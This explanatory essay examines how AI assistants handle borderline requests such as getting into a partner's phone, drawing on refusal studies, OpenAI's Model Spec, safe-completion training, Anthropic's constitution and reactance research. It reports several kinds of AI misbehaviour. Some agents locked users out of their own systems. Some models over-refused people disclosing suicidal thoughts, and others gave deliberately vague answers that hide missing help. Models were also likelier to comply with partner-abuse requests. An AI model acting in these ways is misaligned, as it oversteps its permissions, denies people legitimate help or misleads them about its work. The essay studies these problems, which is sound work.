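# Refusal, warning or reflective question: how AI assistants can answer ethically doubtful requests

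## The request, the possible replies and what counts as success

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Some requests are ethically doubtful, and the companies that build the assistants train them to refuse requests that could lead to harm. Many cases are clear, but borderline requests are hard because some people make them for acceptable reasons and others to do harm, and the text alone does not show which. An assistant can refuse a borderline request, warn the person, help in part, or ask the person to think about what they are doing. The choice affects how much help the person gets, how they feel about the reply and what they do next, and a reply that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

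### One message, three senders

Suppose someone types: "I think my partner is having an affair. Can you help me get into their phone?"

According to Pew Research Center's *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (2020), 34% of American adults with a partner said in October 2019 that they had looked through that partner's phone without the partner's knowledge. Seven in ten of all adults surveyed said this was rarely or never acceptable. Picking up an unlocked phone is a smaller step than getting past a lock, so the 34% figure is only weak evidence of how many people would send the message. Almost a quarter of 2,046 Australian adults thought it reasonable to expect to have a partner's device codes, according to *Track, harass, repeat*, a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

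The sender may have an acceptable reason. Perhaps the couple agreed after an earlier affair that each could look through the other's phone at any time, and the partner has left the phone out for that purpose, but the sender can't open it. People who are being abused also ask assistants about technology. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) draws on 385 survivors' questions from online forums and published research, and reports how experts rated chatbots' answers to a sample of them. An assistant that took every mention of a partner and a device as a sign of bad intent would fail many of these people.

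A second possible sender is an ambivalent user, who wants the uncertainty to end but knows that looking would be a breach the partner might not forgive, and has not decided what to do. For *Experiences After Infidelity via Internet Communication*, Hertlein, Chang and colleagues (2021) ran three focus groups with people in dating relationships and described eight stages that a betrayed partner goes through, starting with intuition and moving to investigation, discovery and confrontation. The ambivalent user is somewhere between intuition and investigation. *So-called privacy breeds evil*, a study of 556 stories of partner surveillance on infidelity forums, found that some posters boasted or gave advice while others asked what to do next. The researchers divided the change in a poster's approach into four stages and argued that there are moments when somebody could safely step in and calm things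 down. Because they inferred those moments from stories that people had chosen to post, the study gives a reason to look for such moments but does not prove that stepping in works.

The message could equally come from someone who is controlling the partner. The affair may be a pretext, or the sender may sincerely believe in it. eSafety uses the term tech-based coercive control for the use of digital technology as part of abusive behaviour, including monitoring, tracking, impersonation and hacking. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) covers five forums where people discussed monitoring a partner's phone, three of them about investigating infidelity. In Input's *Americans are obsessed with digitally stalking their loved ones*, Rosanna Bellini, who worked on both forum studies, called some of the methods chilling because they were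 so calculated. Someone who plans like that is a determined user, meaning a person who has decided on a harmful act and wants only the means. Not all controlling people are determined in this sense. A synthesis of seven research projects with 152 abusive partners found that they differed in how aware they were of their abuse of technology and in how able they were to stop.

The message doesn't show which of these three senders wrote it, and the word "partner" may make an assistant less careful. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six AI systems in December 2025 by asking them to write messages justifying digital abuse. It used 300 pairs of requests that were identical except that the victim was either an intimate partner or a stranger or slight acquaintance. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most often, but when the victim was a partner,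 failures to refuse were 4.4 times as common in one of them and 10.8 times as common in the other. The sample favoured kinds of request that had already avoided refusal, so these ratios do not describe ordinary use, but they do show that a relationship label can make compliance more likely when the harm is the same.

### Five replies

Here are five ways an assistant might answer the message about the phone.

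| Reply | Example | What the assistant withholds | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | "I can't help with that." | All the help | Only to take no for an answer |
| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because going into someone's phone without permission invades their privacy." | All the help | To accept a reason |
| Partial compliance | "Phone makers build the lock to keep everyone but the owner out, and the owner can choose to share the code. I'm leaving out ways round it." | The details that would make harm easier | To make do with general information |
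| Warning | "Opening someone's phone without permission is illegal in many places, and your partner may find out. It's your decision." | Nothing, unless a refusal comes with it | To weigh the consequences |
| Reflective question | "What do you hope that looking would settle for you?" | Nothing, unless a refusal comes with it | To examine their own aims |

A refusal is any reply that withholds the help the user asked for, even if it gives a reason or suggests an alternative, such as a couples counsellor. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into those that give no reason, those that plead inability ("I have no access to phones"), those that cite the assistant's own rules, and those that call the act harmful or wrong. Citing rules places the responsibility with the company, while giving an ethical reason places it with the user. The researchers put 200 harmful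 requests to each of 16 models, and most of the models relied mainly on ethical reasons.

Researchers use "partial compliance" to mean different things, and results for one may not apply to another. Li and colleagues use it for a reply that delivers a recognisable part of the task. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, use it for a deliberately vague answer that looks cooperative and doesn't mention that anything is missing. The example in the table gives general information and openly tells the user that it is incomplete. The user can then explain their situation or look for proper advice, while someone who gets the vague answer may not realise they need to. OpenAI's related term "safe completion" refers to a training method in which the model learns to be as helpful as safety limits on its output allow, instead of choosing between full help and refusal.

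A warning states legal, moral or practical consequences and leaves the choice with the user. It can stand alone or accompany complete instructions. Lyu and colleagues gave "warning plus compliance" its own category and counted it as a failure to refuse, since the user can still use the text despite the disclaimer. By this count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse 3.4% of requests, but the figure drops to 0.7% if only help without a warning counts as failure.

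### What makes a question reflective

A reflective question is an open question that invites the user to examine their own aims, their values or the likely effects of an act. The idea comes largely from teaching. *Reflecting in the Reflection* (2026) defines reflection questions as prompts that lead learners to think critically about their own thinking, decisions and assumptions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) similarly describes critical questions in essay writing as a way to open a student's reasoning to examination without telling the student what to think. Counsellors also use open questions in motivational interviewing, to draw out a person's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. But someone who asks an assistant for help with a phone has not asked for a lesson or counselling, so the assistant cannot assume they will be as willing to answer as a student or client.

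Several other kinds of question look similar to reflective ones. An assistant asks a clarifying question, such as "Is this a phone the two of you share?", to learn what the user wants or why. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) recommends such questions for requests that lack necessary information, and found that models tended to guess the user's intent and answer anyway. Clarifying and reflective questions can overlap. The list of Socratic questions in *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025) includes a category for clarification ("What do you mean by…?") beside others for assumptions, evidence and consequences, because having to define a term can itself make a student think. The two kinds differ in what the answer is for. If the user replies that the partner agreed to share the phone, and the assistant then helps, the question served to clarify. A reflective question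 such as "What do you hope that looking would settle for you?" can make the user think even if they never type an answer.

"How would you like it if someone went through your phone?" is a rhetorical question. Both sides know the only acceptable answer, so the user has nothing to work out. Other questions go further and lecture the user, such as "Have you considered that a healthy relationship rests on trust, and that talking honestly would be the more respectful choice?" Li and colleagues list two features that help to identify a lecture: a negative stance, which presents the request as wrong, and a normative suggestion, which offers an alternative as the morally better course. Normative suggestions can be hard to spot. When the researchers compared an AI model's labels for refusals with those of human coders, the two agreed in about 99% of cases on whether a refusal was explicit, but in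 only about 81% on whether it contained a normative suggestion. A rough test for a single question is whether the user could give an honest answer that the assistant had not already written into it.

The assistant might also ask a question in the same reply as the help, ask first and help once the user has answered, or ask instead of helping. Questioning and refusing are therefore separate choices. Refusing and discouraging are separate too, as a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, shows. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and tried ten chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, Claude and Snapchat's My AI both refused most of the time, but only Claude also reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

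If one group of users gets a question along with help and another gets a flat refusal, any difference between the groups could come from the question or from the help. A fair test of the question would give both groups the same amount of help.

### Three outcomes

How much a reply helps the user is the easiest outcome to measure, because a researcher needs only the text of the reply. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of requests to get round rules, uses this test: "Could the user actually do the thing they asked for after reading this response?" If so, the reply counts as help, whatever caveats it includes. If not, the study separates a hard refusal, where the model barely engages, from a deflection, where it writes at length without enabling the act. A reply that declines the phone request and then discusses trust would be a deflection. Li and colleagues also judge a reply by what it delivers,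 because models sometimes announce a refusal and then help, or agree to help and then don't.

Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to imagine having either a harmless or a harmful motive and to rate each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. Participants liked full help best under either motive. Among replies that held something back, they disliked the vague partial answer least and the bare refusal most. Because participants were playing a part and rating ready-made replies, the ratings do not show how someone with a real suspicion would react. They are also a poor guide to what an assistant should do, since the controlling partner would presumably be satisfied with a reply that gave a working method. Dislike can still have practical effects, because a threat to someone's freedom can produce reactance, an urge to restore that freedom.

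What the user does next matters most for the phone's owner, but the studies of assistants' replies described so far did not follow anyone long enough to observe it. A refusal ends one attempt with one assistant. The user may then give up, speak to the partner or try another system, and four of the six systems tested by Lyu and colleagues refused fewer than 1% of requests. An assistant can therefore get a perfect score for withholding help even if the user gets into the phone later that day.

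In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people and found that a reply can look safe without leading to a good result. In one invented conversation, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A list of gifts contains no forbidden material, but practitioners were alarmed that the reply did not address the relationship. They also worried that a refusal could teach an isolated child that asking for help is pointless, and many wanted chatbots to ask about the situation before advising. These are professional judgements about single exchanges, with no record of what any child did afterwards. The practitioners were also discussing young people who ask in good faith, so their case for more engagement does not extend to a determined user acting in bad faith.

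A reply to the phone request can easily succeed on one outcome and fail on another. A bare refusal keeps the method from the controlling partner, but also from the person who has permission. Instructions preceded by a warning would please almost everyone, but would also tell the controlling partner how to get into the phone. An ambivalent user might find a reflective question irritating and still decide not to open the phone, or might enjoy being listened to and open it anyway.

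### Terms from the trials

Only a comparison can show whether a reply changed what people did. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different treatments by chance, so that the groups are alike on average and a later difference probably comes from the treatment. The control group gets no treatment, the usual treatment or a neutral substitute, and it is hard to interpret a result without knowing which.

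Studies often report yes-or-no outcomes as an odds ratio, which is the odds of the event in one group divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Suppose 40 of 100 people in a control group open the partner's phone (odds of 40 to 60) and 25 of 100 do so after a reflective question (odds of 25 to 75). The odds ratio is 0.5, but the number of people who opened the phone fell by 37.5%.

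Researchers compare scores, such as anger on a seven-point scale, using the standardised mean difference (SMD). This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the averages are 4.0 and 3.4 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the SMD is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

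## Refusal and partial help, and what developers now prescribe

Of the five replies to the message about the phone, only a refusal withholds the whole method from everyone who sends that message. A warning can work only if the user cares about the consequences, and a reflective question only if the user is willing to think. A refusal works without the user's cooperation. The assistant doesn't have to work out whether it is talking to the person with permission, the ambivalent user or the controlling partner, and the user can't get the method by making up an agreement between the couple. Partial compliance has the same strength for the details it leaves out.

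Withholding help achieves less when the user can easily get the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, applies this reasoning to text that a user pastes in. The assistant may translate or summarise some material that it would not write itself, because a person who already has the text gains little from a translation. But the *Model Spec* sometimes calls for refusal even when the information is easy to find. If a user wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume in order to buy enough explosive, the assistant should refuse, although the formula is in school textbooks. If the user merely asks for the volume of such a bomb, the assistant should calculate it. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has announced an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it, so the assistant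 can have grounds to refuse even when refusing won't keep the information from the user.

### The case for a plain refusal

In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous hadad (2026) argued that the best refusal is a simple one. Either the system stops and tells the user that a safeguard has blocked the request, or the model says that it can't help. The company may then ban the account or, in severe cases, alert the authorities, but the refusing model should not make that decision.

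The post responded to AI agents that had done much more than decline, for instance by locking someone out of their own system. Developers train refusal into a model like any other behaviour, hadad argued, so a model that learns to sabotage people for seemingly bad conduct may also do so in other situations. If an agent locks out users who appear to be doing something terrible, an attacker can also get an innocent user locked out by planting an incriminating file. Serious criminals can run the agent on an isolated machine where it has nothing to lock, so ordinary users are the ones harmed by its mistakes.

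A reflective question doesn't lock anyone out, so most of this does not count against asking one, but some of the argument also applies to conversation. A plain refusal is predictable, and an attacker who triggers one gets nothing else. It is also honest, since the user knows the assistant won't help and can look elsewhere. And it does not try to change the user's aims, whereas an assistant that goes on to probe someone's motives is trying to influence them, however gently, and may have guessed wrong about who they are.

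### What a plain refusal costs

The main objection to refusing is that most of the people refused may be innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send the message about the phone and 50 of them are determined to get in against the partner's will. If 40 of those 50 would find a method elsewhere, refusing everybody prevents ten intrusions and turns away 950 people who were not set on harm. On these figures, refusal is justified only if an intrusion is more than 95 times as bad as being turned away. It may well be that bad here, because someone with permission can usually ask the partner to unlock the phone. Refusal would be much harder to defend if the innocent majority had no other good source of help.

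The other objection is that a refusal tends to end the conversation. Developers train models to hold firm after refusing, as hadad pointed out, because someone trying to get round the safeguards would also offer a persuasive explanation. An innocent user who explains themselves may therefore still be refused, and a bare refusal gives them no hint of what else to try.

OpenAI treats a bare refusal as a mistake in some cases and as the right answer in others. In one example, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. Replying "Sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a violation because the user has a permissible goal. The assistant should decline to help with the forgery and offer to explain how to appeal an insurer's decision. But when a user asks how to multiply a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen, OpenAI recommends that same reply.

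### The parts of a refusal

Assistants usually add something when they refuse. Of the 3,200 replies Li and colleagues collected, 77% were refusals, 17% were full compliance and 4% were partial compliance. In most of the other cases, a safety filter blocked the request before the model could answer.

The most common part of a refusal is an explanation. In about 70% of refusals, the assistant gave an ethical or legal reason. It cited its own rules in 6%, said it was unable to help in 1%, and gave no reason in the remaining 23%. Plain refusals without a reason, which hadad recommends, came largely from older models and have become unusual. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%.

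An assistant can explain a refusal without including a negative stance, which is a judgement that the request is wrong. Refusals about suicide and self-harm included this judgement least often, but around 40% of them still did, although clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude. The researchers use a separate label, statement of principle, for a broad moral principle that the reply does not adapt to the request, such as "everyone deserves to be treated with respect". The user learns nothing about their own case from such a statement.

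Softer elements, such as apologies and empathy, are rarer. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Expressions of empathy appeared in 23% of refusals about sex-related crimes and 8% of those about hate. When a user asked for chatrooms that distribute child abuse material, one model declined and gave the number of a helpline for people struggling with attraction to children. Under the coding scheme, this reply counts as concern for the user's welfare, but it also implies that the user is attracted to children.

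In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it supplied different, safer material in the same reply. The 39% figure is approximate because the AI model that labelled the refusals agreed with human coders on only 83% of a test sample. All these rates come from requests that an automated classifier had marked as unsafe, and assistants may be less strict with borderline requests.

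### How safe-completion training works

One aim of OpenAI's safe-completion training is for the model to give users safer material in place of what they asked for. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) described the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

Under the older approach, developers trained a model to comply fully when a request looked harmless and to refuse when it looked malicious. This works for requests that are plainly one or the other. It works badly for dual-use requests, a kind of borderline request common in fields such as biology and computer security, because the model has to guess the user's purpose. A wrong guess either gives a malicious user every detail or leaves an honest user with nothing.

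Safe-completion training moves the judgement from the request to the answer:

1. The model writes an answer to a request.
2. A grading model checks the answer against OpenAI's safety policy and gives it a safety score, which is lower for more serious breaches.
3. The answer also gets a score for helpfulness. It can earn this by doing the task, or by explaining why it can't and pointing to a safe way towards the user's goal.
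4. Multiplying the two scores gives the reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

Because the two scores are multiplied, an answer that scores 0 for safety earns no reward, however helpful it is. Three replies to the phone message, with invented scores between 0 and 1, illustrate this. Full instructions for getting past the lock might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains what the lock is for and suggests how to raise the suspicion with the partner might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.5. Training therefore favors the third reply, without requiring the model to judge what kind of person sent the message.

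OpenAI used safe completion for GPT-5 and compared that model with o3, an earlier model trained to either refuse or comply. The two differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with models that differed in their safety training. In both comparisons, safe completion made answers safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and more helpful. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less severe.

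That is good evidence about the first of the three outcomes, the help that a reply gives. But the reward doesn't depend on what the user does next. The method also still disadvantages innocent users, because someone with permission to open the phone gets the same incomplete answer as everyone else.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The *Model Spec* of October 2025 prescribes partial help when information has both harmful and legitimate uses. The assistant should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic advice that could raise the risk. If asked about methamphetamine, for example, it may name the chemical components and describe the dangers and the law, but it must not give quantities, temperatures or durations, whatever reason the user offers.

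OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information in another context. For example, it should list common shoplifting methods for a shopkeeper who wants to look out for them, but refuse a user who asks for tips on how to shoplift. OpenAI accepts that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. It regards that as misuse by a person, which it addresses through its usage policies and action against accounts. After refusing, the assistant may state the likely consequences or gently suggest an alternative, without condescending to the user or shaming them.

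If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the assistant should normally assume good intentions and comply. It should never decide whether to refuse by asking about the user's intent. In the bomb example, asking "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" counts as a violation. OpenAI doesn't explain this rule there, but its rules on political persuasion offer a parallel. The assistant must not write persuasion tailored to a particular person, even when the user claims to be that person, because anyone could claim that. Asking about intent has the same weakness, since a dishonest user knows which answer will get the help.

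The clarifying question "Is this a phone the two of you share?" would break this rule if the assistant meant to help after a yes and refuse after a no. The assistant could ask the reflective question "What do you hope that looking would settle for you?" as long as its help didn't depend on the answer. Clarifying questions remain acceptable when the assistant needs to know what the task is.

Reflective questions can break a different rule. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should write the plan and mention the heavy regulation. Opening with a list of ethical questions for the user to consider is a violation, because it demands a moral justification for a lawful business before giving help that the user is entitled to.

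On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

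OpenAI's updated Model Spec comes closer than the old one to describing a reflective question. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concerns a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point out what the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant following this can ask "How do you want things to stand between you tomorrow?" but must send the email if the user still wants it sent.

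Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. The angry email is fairly easy, because much of the harm from sending it will fall on the sender. In the phone case, a bad decision would hurt the partner, who isn't in the conversation, so respect for the user's choice isn't enough to decide how the assistant should respond.

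These documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI has admitted that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The gap appears to be wide in refusals. OpenAI asks for refusals that don't judge the user, but Li and colleagues' study found that its models' refusals grew more judgemental between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3.

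### Questions about personal decisions

OpenAI had already prescribed questions for conversations about high-stakes personal decisions. It announced this as new behaviour in an August 2025 statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. OpenAI wrote that if a user asks, for example, whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the user think the decision through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer.

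The *Model Spec* published two months later has a similar case, in which the recommended reply begins by telling the user that only they can decide. In another case, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand them. The assistant sympathises and asks whether the user has thought about telling the friends about these feelings. The question suggests a course of action, so it is less open than a strictly reflective one.

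OpenAI also gives an example of when a question is not enough. A user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user seems untroubled, the assistant may ask whether there have been times when the newscasters didn't mention what the user was thinking. If the belief is causing distress, the same reply is flawed, and the assistant should respond to the distress and suggest talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts.

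The breakup is a lawful choice that belongs to the user, who has asked for help making it. Someone who asks how to get into a partner's phone has asked for a method, and the answer also affects the partner. OpenAI's policy on personal decisions therefore supports asking the ambivalent user questions, because that user has a decision to make. It gives no reason to replace a refusal with a question when the sender may be the controlling partner.

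### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic sets out its guidance for Claude in a long document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version lists a few things that Claude must never do and leaves most other requests to Claude's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's use of principles and rules of action.

Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, the constitution suggests that it imagine 1,000 different people sending the same borderline request and choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the harm would be slight or the benefit to the rest would be large. For example, Claude should answer a question about which household chemicals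 are dangerous to combine, because Anthropic expects most people who ask to be curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find.

A user's stated reason can change Claude's reply even though Claude can't check it. The reason may make an innocent purpose more likely, and if the user has lied, part of the responsibility shifts to them. A stated intention to do harm counts against helping. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want it to kill their sister. In that case Claude may address the stated intent, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user says they were joking.

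Anthropic's list of faults includes assuming bad intent without good reason, adding too many warnings, and moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. Claude need not always explain a refusal, but it should be open about not helping. It must not give a deliberately weakened answer while implying that this is the best it can do. This rules out the vague partial reply that participants in Zheng and colleagues' study disliked least, but Claude may still help with part of a request if it says that its help is partial.

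The two companies often reach similar replies by different methods. OpenAI's ban on screening questions is firm and easy to check. Anthropic's thought experiment handles cases that no rule anticipates, but its result depends on Claude's assumptions about the 1,000 senders. For the phone message, nobody has the figures needed to check those assumptions.

### Refusing the help without refusing the person

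An assistant can refuse to give someone a harmful method and still talk to them. This distinction is clearest when a person discloses suicidal thoughts without asking for a method, because there may be nothing harmful to withhold and a refusal would only deny them a conversation.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An AI judge decided whether each reply engaged with the person. Giving a helpline number counted as refusal only if it replaced engagement. A second judge checked the replies for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring part of what the person had disclosed, showing stigma or affirming a harmful belief.

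Without special instructions, Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9% to 19%. Most of the other models hardly ever refused, but a model that engaged could still reply badly. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model, and the main problem was inattention to what the person had said.

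The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. They compared the average internal activity produced by ordinary harmful requests with the average for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide. The difference gives a "refusal direction", a pattern that accompanies refusing. Results in the open models suggested that the same pattern contributes to refusals of people in distress, as if the models were treating a disclosure as a dangerous request. When the researchers removed the pattern from two models, refusals fell, but the replies did not reliably become safer, and some became worse.

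Goel and colleagues got better results when they gave the models a protocol from clinicians for acknowledging the disclosure, checking whether the person was safe and connecting them with support. The protocol consistently reduced both refusals and faults. Merely telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but did not reliably improve their replies. The study measured the quality of replies to single messages, as judged by AI models, so it cannot show whether any reply helped the person who wrote the post.

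A request for help getting into a partner's phone may need refusing, so the comparison is only partial, but the two decisions can still be made separately. An assistant could say, "I won't help you get into the phone. What has happened to make you suspect an affair?" This reply reveals none of the method, and the person who has permission, the ambivalent user and even the controlling partner can all respond to it.

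## Reactance and how users take a refusal

How the sender takes a refusal may affect whether they answer a question that follows it. Someone who feels that an assistant is bossing them about may want even more to see inside the phone. That would be reactance, the main psychological reason to think that a refusal could make harm more likely.

### Brehm's four steps

The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the idea in 1966, in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance*. It has four steps:

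1. A person believes that they are free to do a particular thing.
2. Something threatens that freedom or takes it away, such as a ban, an order or heavy-handed advice.
3. The threat arouses reactance, a motive to get the freedom back.
4. The person tries to restore the freedom.

Reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person and when the threat is more serious. It is also stronger when the threat seems to extend to other freedoms, as when a teenager takes a ban on one party to mean a ban on all of them. Someone who never thought they had the freedom should feel no reactance. For example, few people resent being unable to take money from a stranger's bank account.

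The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing, but people can also do something similar, decide that the forbidden option was the best one all along, or become hostile to whoever threatened the freedom. Which of these a user does matters a great deal to the owner of the phone, because a user who calls the assistant useless and closes the window has expressed reactance without hurting anyone.

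### Measuring reactance

Brehm inferred reactance from what people did. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a way to measure it directly. They gave students messages about flossing and alcohol, some worded much more forcefully than others. The students rated how much the message had threatened their freedom to choose, and how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated it made them. They also wrote down their thoughts, and coders picked out those that argued against the message. Dillard and Shen found anger and counter-arguing so hard to separate that they treated the two as signs of a single state.

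In a 2013 meta-analysis, Stephen Rains pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants. Dillard and Shen's account fitted the combined data better than rival accounts, including the view that reactance is simply anger. Messages that threatened people's freedom tended to produce more anger and counter-arguing, and people who reacted this way tended to agree less with the message. The studies mostly measured attitudes and intentions just after people had read something, so they are weak evidence about what people did later.

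The full measure helps separate reactance from ordinary disappointment. Someone who finds a shop out of milk is frustrated, but nobody has tried to control them. Most research on AI refusals relies on asking users whether a refusal was frustrating or unsatisfying, and those questions alone can't distinguish the two reactions.

### The argument that refusals backfire

In Brehm's terms, the argument that a refusal backfires needs four premises:

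1. The user believed they were free to do something.
2. The refusal threatens that freedom.
3. The user responds to the threat with reactance, and does not simply accept it.
4. Reactance makes the user more likely to commit the harmful act than they would have been after a different reply.

The argument can fail at the last premise even if the rest is true, because a user can be furious and still give up.

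It can also fail at the start, because the phone message involves two freedoms: the freedom to look in the phone and the freedom to get the assistant's help. "I can't help with that" takes away the help but leaves the user as free as before to pick up the phone, guess the code or ask the partner for it. The obvious way to restore the freedom to get help is to reword the request or try another assistant, and some users do move to less strict models. They might well find a working method that way, but they would find it because they still wanted one, not because the refusal had made the phone more tempting.

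A refusal that comments on the act is more likely to threaten the user's freedom to look through the phone. "Going through someone's phone is a betrayal, and you should talk to your partner instead" tells the user both what not to do and what to do. Most of the refusals Li and colleagues collected gave an ethical or legal reason, so they were of this kind or close to it.

The senders also differ in how free they believe they are to open the phone. The person with permission has good reason to believe they are allowed to, and the ambivalent user half believes it. A controlling partner may feel more entitled than either of them. If so, the theory predicts strong reactance both in the sender who most deserves help and in the one who least deserves it. An assistant therefore couldn't tell from an angry reply which of them it was talking to.

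### How wording changes the threat

Forceful wording makes a message feel more threatening. Researchers usually test this by comparing phrases such as "you must" and "you have to" with milder ones such as "you might consider". A speaker can also reduce the threat by reminding listeners that they are free to choose. In an experiment published in 2000, Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual had someone ask passers-by in France for bus money. Of those who were simply asked, 10% gave something, compared with 47.5% of those who were also told they were free to accept or refuse.

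Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis covered 42 studies of this "but you are free" technique, with more than 22,000 participants. Reminding people that they were free to refuse made them more likely to comply in most settings, though less so when they did not have to decide on the spot. Politeness alone may not have the same effect. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) describes a comparison by Carpenter and Pascual of direct requests, polite requests and direct requests followed by the reminder. People found the version with the reminder the least threatening and complied with it most.

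An assistant could borrow the technique by adding "What you do about your suspicion is up to you" to a refusal. This makes clear that it is declining to help, not trying to control what the user does. But the studies mostly concerned harmless favours in which people gave up something of their own, such as bus money. Opening a partner's phone would invade the partner's privacy, and a controlling user might take the reminder as permission.

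Cox and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's wording by asking 158 American adults to imagine two situations, one that mainly affected themselves and one that affected society. In one, the participant has learned that they have high blood pressure and has resolved to eat better, but now intends to have a large fast-food meal. The participant told the chatbot about the plan, and it responded with a correction in one of three styles. The direct version told people what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version used phrases such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered…". In the third style, verbal leakage, the chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip, said "um" and hastily corrected itself.

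On a seven-point scale, average anger was 2.45 after the direct style, 2.39 after leakage and 1.73 after the polite style. The difference between direct and polite is a more than medium effect (SMD = 0.70). The sense of a threat to freedom was also lowest after the polite style, at 2.00, compared with 2.75 after the direct style and 2.83 after leakage. All of these averages are below the middle of the scale, so most people stayed fairly calm even after the direct style.

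The researchers also asked participants to describe in their own words how the reply had affected their plan. One of the team coded the answers without knowing which style each person had seen. After the direct style, 52% of answers described no effect on the plan and 11% described a change to it. After the polite style, 27% described no effect and 33% described a change, and the figures for leakage fell in between. A few people described the reply backfiring. One wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing the chatbot was right.

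These participants were somewhat like the ambivalent user, because they were imagining someone who had resolved to do one thing and was about to do another. But the chatbot withheld nothing from them, and the choices were about matters such as supper, bedtime and watering the garden. The polite messages were also often questions that suggested the answer, so their success is better evidence for gentle suggestion than for reflective questions. The model's instructions ruled out follow-up questions. Although politeness reduced anger, participants did not report that it made them stop and think any more than the other styles did. Some found it bland and said they would forget it.

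Softer wording may do even less to stop people asking again. Cox and colleagues mention a study by Johnson and others on how people refuse a friend's request. Words such as "may" and "could" made the refusal seem more polite but did not necessarily discourage the friend from asking again.

### Final and negotiable restrictions

People resist some restrictions, but many complain only briefly about a new rule and then defend it. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons tried to explain the difference in a 2012 paper. They told participants about a coming restriction, such as a lower speed limit in cities. Some learned that it would definitely take effect, while others learned that there was a small chance it would not.

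People who faced a restriction that was sure to take effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did, and placed less value on the freedom they were about to lose. The researchers call this rationalisation. People who faced a restriction that might still fall through showed reactance, viewing it less favourably than the control group and valuing the freedom more.

If users treat refusals in the same way, a refusal that looks final should provoke less resistance than one that looks open to argument. This somewhat supports the plain refusal that hadad recommends, and counts against a reply such as "I can't help unless I know you have permission", which shows the user exactly what to say next.

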